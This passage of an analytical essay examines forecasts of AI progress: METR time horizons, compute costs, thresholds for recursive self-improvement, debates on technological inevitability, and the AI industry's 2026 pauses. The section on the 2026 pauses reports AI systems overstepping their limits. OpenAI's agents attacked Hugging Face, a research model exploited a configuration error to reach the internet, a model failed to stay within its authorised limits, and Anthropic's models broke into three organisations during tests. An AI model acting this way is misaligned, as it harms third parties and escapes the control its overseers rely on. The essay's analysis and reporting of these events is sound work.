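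Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Newport reads the chart as showing a horizon of 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%. Extending the logistic curve behind METR's measure from those two points gives a horizon of only about four minutes at 99%. This estimate is rough, because METR hasn't measured reliability at that level and the curve may be wrong so far from the data. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has done. If METR is right, requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks we can hand to a model today but has little effect on how fast their length grows.

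### Computing power and its cost

An exponential trend in results can depend on an exponential trend in inputs. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. If chips give 40% more computing power per dollar each year, budgets have to grow about 2.9-fold a year to sustain that trend. At that rate, the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 would become $56 billion in 2027, $163 billion in 2028 and $477 billion in 2029. A company might find the money for one or two of these increases, but they can't continue for long without enormous growth in revenue or much cheaper chips. The forecasters whom Alexander considers best informed expect current scaling to last a few more years.

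*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, examines the effects of slower growth in computing power. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as training, so a slowdown would also delay better methods. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the growth rate of the time horizon falls in proportion to the growth rate of computing power.

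Suppose horizons double every four months while computing power grows 4.1-fold a year. If computing power only doubled each year, its growth rate would be about half as high, and horizons would take about eight months to double. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would then take about 27 months instead of 14. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take nearly five years instead of a little over two. The trend would still be exponential, but a forecast that extended the old trend would have put the working-year horizon more than two years too early.

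Reinforcement learning may have made recent growth unusually fast. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that companies could at first scale up reinforcement learning enormously because it used so little computing power. If pre-training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 1, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by only 9%, from 101 units to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, to 200, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large, at 1,100. Companies can't repeat the early increases, which required little extra computing power.

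Ord also thought the returns were poor. From charts OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that using 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning would improve scores about as much as using 100 times as much when running the model. This is compatible with Amodei's observation that scores rise with the logarithm of training time. The charts covered only one early model on a mathematics contest, though, so the returns could be better with newer methods or better training environments. METR's results up to May 2026 don't show the slowdown we would expect from Ord's argument as reinforcement learning comes to take up most of training budgets.

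Practice costs more on longer tasks. Mechanize estimated that one practice attempt costs $7.50. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to the length of the task, an attempt at a task 32 times as long would cost $240, and a batch of 64 attempts would cost more than $15,000. Cheaper tokens would offset some of this, but a developer who relies on practice still has to pay for five doublings in task length to get a model from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a little over six weeks.

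Factors other than growth in training compute can also change the trend. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute hadn't caused this. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. A forecaster who tracks only the size of training runs would miss such a change.

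### How far to extend a curve

If targeted work drives much of the progress, the time-horizon trend applies most directly to the kind of task that METR measures. Other work, even inside AI companies, can be very different. Using data published by the companies, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

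Part of this gap comes from the people whose work METR times. A programmer new to a project may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it, which would leave a gap of only three- or fourfold. If the remaining gap stayed constant, a forecaster could correct for it by adding some months to each date. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for unclear or impossible tasks. Still, the slower growth is a reason not to use the coding trend to predict the automation of research, let alone law or nursing.

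The forecast should also state what has to continue for the trend to hold. For programming, this includes growing budgets for computing power and a supply of harder tasks that software can check. Forecasters can monitor both. If suppliers can no longer produce month-long tasks with reliable graders, or if companies stop increasing their spending on them, forecasters have reason to expect slower progress before benchmark scores show it. Constant spending isn't enough if advances are getting harder to find, as in the example of constant yearly attempts. If developers find a way to train on work that only people can judge, the trend could continue after automatic checks run out.

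Even if all these conditions hold, uncertainty about the doubling time makes distant forecasts much less precise. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The faster rate gives a horizon 2.2 times as long as the slower one after one year, 4.9 times after two years and 24 times after four. A 16-hour horizon would grow to about 370 to 1,800 hours in two years, or roughly nine working weeks to most of a working year. The full uncertainty is larger, because this range assumes that the 16-hour starting point is exact and that the trend does not change.

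## Whether AI can do the improving itself

If progress depends on skilled people solving particular problems, it could speed up once AI systems can solve those problems themselves. A company with a good enough automated researcher could use computing power to build training environments, filter data or look for a successor to the Transformer. The company could then get targeted work by buying general inputs, and much of the disagreement between the two views would disappear.

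The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers can improve recursively without any program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from one cycle increase the organisation's ability to make more.

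### When the loop sustains itself

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought was certain may not happen. AI self-improvement can speed up without extra people or chips only if each round of improvement raises research output by more than the added difficulty of the next round reduces it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

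Suppose a company needs 12 months to double its training efficiency, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Its staff and chips stay the same, so only better AI can raise its research output. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI doesn't help | Each doubling raises output 1.2-fold | Each doubling raises output 1.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
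| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Third | 27 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| Fourth | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 60.8 | 29.3 | 5.8 |
| All five | 158 | 98 | 43 |

With a 1.2-fold rise, AI saves the company five years over the five doublings, but progress still slows because 1.2 is less than 1.5. With a 1.8-fold rise, each doubling takes five sixths as long as the one before. Taken literally, this would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so in practice something such as a shortage of chips would eventually slow progress.

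A company below the threshold can still speed up by hiring people and buying chips. If the company in the 1.2-fold column also doubled its research output this way after the first doubling, the second doubling would take 7.5 months instead of 15. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress in research generally can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if more people work in parallel and share their results. The faster growth that METR found in Anthropic's capability scores is therefore not enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

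A loop above the threshold can also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if AI can improve only a process that accounts for half the cost of training, it can't cut the total cost by more than half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

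### Lambert and Greenblatt on messy research

Nathan Lambert's April 2025 essay on Interconnects partly responded to AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents develop into research agents and make AI research many times faster. Lambert argues that this could happen only if research were held back solely by the difficulty of writing code and using chips efficiently.

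He describes machine-learning research as much messier than that. Researchers explore the data, develop intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run on little more than a hunch. AI systems are becoming good at rapid trial and error toward narrow targets, such as lower prediction error. Lambert thinks this can make a model a bit better, but that it isn't the kind of thinking that led people to try GPT-3 or o1.

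He also sees data and computing power as limits. Progress has followed the growth of computing power too closely for him to believe in a self-reinforcing loop, and he doubts that companies short of chips would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing. He expected AI to work "hand-in-hand" with people for the next few years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, replied in the comments that AI 2027 already accounts for much of this. In the forecast, fully automated coding makes AI research only about five times faster, and Greenblatt guesses three. The forecast reaches a 25-fold speed-up only with AI that outperforms people at all of AI research, including messy work with data and the discovery of new paradigms.

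The size of the difference follows from Amdahl's law, under which the steps you can't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the others. If coding took 80% of research time and became instantaneous, research would be at most five times faster, because the other 20% would remain. To make research 25 times faster, AI would have to eliminate 96% of the time it takes. Anthropic says it has already met this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

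In reply, Greenblatt asks instead how long it would take to get from automated coding to an automated researcher. AI 2027 assumes this would take people about five years without AI help, and less with it. Greenblatt estimates three to ten years for people working without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. He points out that the field went from AlexNet to GPT-4 in about ten years, though he concedes that much of that progress came from growing computing power.

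He also suggested that a model could learn research judgment by proposing ideas, testing whether they improve performance at small scale, and receiving a reward for the ones that do. It could also practise predicting the results of training runs. On the shortage of chips, he argued that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9- to 40-fold a year, and that automated researchers that sped this up could save more computing power than they used.

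In reply, Lambert said that he and Greenblatt disagreed on basic assumptions. He thinks large gains in research speed come from computing power rather than ability, and that the current gains don't necessarily bring scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt accepted that this could be a major reason they disagree, and that the five-year estimate isn't well grounded.

Greenblatt is right that an objection to automated coding doesn't apply to AI that can do everything a researcher does. But his training method relies on small experiments, which can miss inventions like the Transformer whose advantage grows with scale. A model trained this way might become excellent at finding small improvements, like those in the NanoGPT speedrun, without learning to recognise a large one.

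### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research, but they are self-reported. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

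IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned the automation levels.

Claude therefore both did the work and rated it, and outsiders can't check the ratings against the private records. That may change. In Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic repeats its plan to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own employees have.

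Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast research is. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Faster work on the other tasks would add to this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's assessment from August that AI makes the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

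Some surveys suggest larger gains. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are people's estimates of their own productivity gains. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

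Cunningham and colleagues cite a more direct test of the judgment Lambert thinks models lack, in which Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence against Lambert's claim, but it is also self-reported, and making one good decision in a project is easier than running the whole project.

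### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues break the strength of the loop into three quantities. The acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

- $r$ is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI labour.
- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from raising a model's ECI by one point.
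- $c$ is the number of ECI points a model gains when training efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms).

They set $r$ at 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data put $c$ at about 6.5. The product is then greater than 1 only if $u$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

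Nobody has measured $u$ properly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives

$$u \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold. The paper's authors also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If research is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic's August assessment says, the same calculation gives at most about 4%.

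But the 9% figure is an average, and the most recent points may have added much more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the estimate would be 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast training efficiency improves. With Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, and research effort still tripling, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough. With the 1.6-fold yearly gain found in the small-model experiments, the threshold would be about 36%. So the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable but could easily be wrong.

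Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the debate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power for experiments. This would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, millions of automated researchers would soon be waiting for their experiments to run.

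### Whether faster AI research would bring general ability

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His argument has four steps:

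1. Models become good at what they get to practise.
2. For most tasks, companies have text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.
3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate without access to the real task. Some of the information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until a product reaches them.

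Reed illustrates the second step with the board game Dominion. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for it but isn't great at playing it, which he attributes to training that rewards advice for looking good rather than for winning. For the fourth step, he notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If automatic grading is this unreliable in programming, an isolated group of automated researchers could raise scores in other fields for a long time without making their models more useful. He concludes that general ability will have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

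Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility in their model by separating the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, only the narrow ones have to be strong for training efficiency to accelerate. Patel has similar doubts, and says in the introduction to *Ryan Greenblatt*, his debate with Greenblatt, that human expert data underlies most of today's progress and could hold back self-improvement.

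The best reply is that automated researchers might discover a better way for models to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores could find a method that lets models learn from very few examples while they work, so they wouldn't need a large record of every job in advance. Reed anticipates this and objects that researchers can't judge a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But researchers already have many kinds of problems, and could hold some back to test whether a method works on unfamiliar ones, much as ARC-AGI-3 does with games.

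A commenter on Reed's essay adds that the ability to generalise may improve in sudden steps. In an effect called grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. The commenter also expects industries where AI is easy to introduce, perhaps including online business software, to supply enough data for such a step cheaply. Nobody knows how much data that would take, so the argument is a reason to doubt Reed's confidence but not a basis for predicting a sudden improvement.

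These replies weaken the third step of Reed's argument more than the fourth. A model that learns quickly on the job still needs access to a workplace, and a drug trial or a building project takes time however clever the participants are. But if one model could learn from thousands of workplaces at once and share what it learned, the period of slow deployment could be much shorter than Reed expects.

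## Whether anyone could choose a different pace

Progress that depends on deliberate work could still be inevitable if, whenever one company gives up, another takes over. This idea is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt to it.

### The argument for inevitability

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner made a cautious case that technology follows one main route, so no society could reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that most advances are small steps. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

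He attributed this order to the prerequisites of each step. Building a steam engine takes some knowledge of how steam behaves and an industry that can cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries then have to adapt their products, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

Heilbroner didn't claim to have proved this, and he ruled out timetables of future discoveries. He also accepted that some societies put little effort into technology. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device in antiquity, long before anyone used steam to drive a mill. Heilbroner's argument is therefore about the order of inventions in societies that want them. AI has prerequisites too. Reinforcement learning can't teach a model a task it never succeeds at. But once a model sometimes succeeds at both programming and using websites,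 prerequisites don't determine which one a developer improves first.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much stronger claim. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say that any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, the company that sells training tasks to AI developers.

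The first evidence Barnett and colleagues give is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and a hereditary nobility, although their civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

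Their second line of evidence is competition. A country that rejected AI would fall far behind, and a company that kept its human workers would struggle against rivals that automated. They argue that societies can easily restrict nuclear power, an apparent counterexample, because coal and gas are good substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American limits on encryption software in the 1990s also failed. They accept that human cloning seems to be a real exception, but they think one generation of restraint reveals little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage.

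### The argument that people have a choice

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, had already argued the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The essay lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of humans. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

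Technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

She also questions whether competition forces anyone to race. In one of her examples, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds spends 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a chance $p$ of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units instead. The table gives one player's average result.

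| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Grace sets $p$ at 50%. Building then brings −1 if the rival holds back, compared with 0 for holding back too, and −6 if the rival builds, compared with −10 for holding back. Each player therefore does better by matching the other. Under the formulas, this holds whenever $p$ is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is better whatever the rival does, and above it, holding back is.

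The numbers in Grace's game are invented, and she cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at only 5 to 10%. But in the game, a disaster is no worse than losing to the rival. If it were ten times worse, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. So whether AI companies are in a race where holding back leaves them worse off depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, as well as how likely.

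Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) doubt the predictions behind the race. They trace disputes over whether AI will transform society to three questions they think science can't settle: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovations will outpace the new bottlenecks they run into. Forecasters have gone wrong both by assuming growth would continue and by assuming it would level off. The historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal extraction and predicted almost infinitely fast progress by 2025. Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

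These are good reasons to distrust confident claims about the distant future. They matter less for the next few years, because people can find out whether a pause slowed progress without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and states that are sure someone will build human-level AI have a strong reason to get there first. In Grace's game, for example, a player who is certain that the rival will build does better by building too at a 50% risk, even though both would have been better off holding back.

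The AI researcher Kulveit similarly objects, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Kulveit suggests that people might learn to coordinate better and then choose which technologies to develop.

### Testing the historical cases

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology doesn't depend on one inventor. If Hall had never lived, Héroult would still have found the process. But it doesn't show how long the invention had been possible before somebody succeeded. The step from discovering penicillin to making it a drug was available for 11 years, although part of that delay was technical, because chemists who tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s failed.

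The Aztec comparison has the same weakness. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The Spanish also arrived with iron weapons and guns, which the Aztecs lacked. Aztec and Spanish societies had much in common, but they made some of the same advances centuries or millennia apart.

A two-year delay like GPT-4's hardly matters in the history of aluminium, but two years is a long time in AI. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, from 15-minute tasks to 16-hour tasks. A delay of that length could give a government time to write and pass a law before much more capable models arrive.

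Barnett and colleagues' exceptions are sensible, but they narrow the claim to technologies that bring large, quick advantages and have no good substitute. AI as a whole may be one of these, but a model six weeks newer than the last usually isn't, because the old model is a good substitute for most purposes. By Barnett and colleagues' own reasoning, then, short delays should be fairly easy.

The Cosmos Institute, which published a point-by-point reply to their essay, wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning powerful AI that leaves people in control of the future. If such a substitute worked nearly as well as full automation, people would give up less by restricting full automation.

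Many of Grace's examples are delays too. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that moved genes between organisms. They resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and a company was selling insulin from engineered bacteria by 1982. A scientist in China altered the genes of human embryos that became babies, and a court later sent him to prison. Caution didn't prevent the first use of this technology, but it has so far limited its spread.

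*Technological inevitability* (2008) gives two other counterexamples, the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax videocassette. The water mill was another case of delay, since it later spread across Europe. Betamax lost to VHS, a rival format that did the same job. People's choices determined which design won, but home video still arrived.

The history of nuclear weapons provides evidence for both sides. Restraint didn't prevent their development, but only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Neither side's examples show how often restraint succeeds, because each side chose cases that suited its argument. Technologies that people abandoned early are also easy to overlook, which probably makes restraint seem rarer than it is.

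### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version had 1,171 signatories, including Jared Kaplan, whose team found the 2020 scaling law, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They accepted much of Barnett and colleagues' account of competition, but thought that coordination could change the outcome.

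OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, as it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that other research, training and customer products continued.

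The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access.

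OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had released version 6.2 by 26 November, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned it in *AI #196*. Users therefore waited at most eight weeks longer than planned for a newer Astra.

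Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements didn't themselves stop any training.

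Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested three days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together. But he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). His opposition made a legal limit less likely but didn't prevent companies from pausing voluntarily.

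On 30 November Amodei announced the last and longest of the delays, postponing pre-training of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, that smaller research projects would continue, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, so commercial pressure evidently didn't rule out a delay of this size.

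### Whether the trend moved

Suppose time horizons double every four months and a pause stops all progress while it lasts. The table shows how much shorter the horizon would be at the end of the pause than if there had been no pause.

| Pause | Length | Reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 6% |
| OpenAI, summer | 2 weeks | 8% |
| Anthropic, from November | 6 weeks | 21% |
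| A hypothetical long pause | 1 year | 88% |

The real reductions were probably smaller, because other work continued. METR's chart couldn't show even a 21% difference, because its estimates for individual models are much less precise than that. METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities in November, but we should expect that whether or not the pauses had any effect.

OpenAI's new security controls may slow it more than either of its pauses. They add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If that increase applied to all training, and computing power grew 4.1-fold a year, OpenAI would need about seven weeks of growth to offset the extra 20%. After that, progress would continue at the old rate.

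### Proposals in December

By early December 2026 the main companies were proposing stronger limits than they had adopted. Amodei's second essay offers five principles for American law, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

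Pachocki had suggested measuring such a limit by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token. Companies would agree not to train models past a set level until they could monitor them well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the proposal included no first threshold and no binding agreement existed. The article gives scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, but standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must use some other scale.

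Such a limit would mainly restrain pre-training. Pachocki concedes that reasoning methods can improve a model's abilities without changing the score. A company at the limit could therefore keep building training environments for programming or biology, and if the targeted-work view is right, much of its progress would continue.

### How closely rivals follow

A common objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones by release date. It adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

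The gap is so small partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy published ideas, and buy the same training environments later at lower prices. The think tank IFP estimated that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for this split is thin.

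If the estimate is roughly right, a slowdown by the leaders would also slow their followers. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Giving up computing power would also shrink the lead less than it seems. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling accounts for an equal part of the 13 months, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

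If American companies stopped development completely, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, and then move ahead. Catching up would take seven to nine months at their current pace, but they would probably need longer as they ran out of better models to copy.

Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also come from Chinese companies. How far these companies lag is therefore a rough guide to how soon a new ability becomes available to everyone. Pausing development later would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

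### Whether, when and in which fields first

People's choices have the least effect on whether a capability arrives at all. To prevent it permanently, every company and state that could develop it would have to abstain, and more of them could develop it as computing gets cheaper. If chips provide 40% more computing power per dollar each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $35 million in ten years, even without better methods. A capability can also fail to arrive because nobody will pay for it, as happened with a faster successor to the SR-71, but that is unlikely while so many investors and governments want AI.

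Companies have more control over when a new capability arrives. The pauses of 2026 changed the timing by weeks at most, but a leading company that acts alone can delay a capability until the next company reaches it. If every American company stopped, the delay could last seven to nine months, or over a year if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. A longer delay would need an international agreement or control over the supply of chips.

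Developers' choices have the most effect on which fields improve first. METR put computer use about two years behind programming. Even if only a quarter of that gap came from developers' decision to concentrate on code, that decision would have delayed computer use by six months, longer than any pause in 2026. The decision also required no agreement between companies. Companies behind the leaders can reinforce such a choice, because they learn from whatever the leaders' models do well. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies are closest to American ones in coding, where users can see a model's code and actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

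Developers can't choose each ability separately. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws, for example, seems to have come largely from its understanding of code. A company that wanted to postpone such skills might have to slow its work on programming ability, which many customers are paying for.
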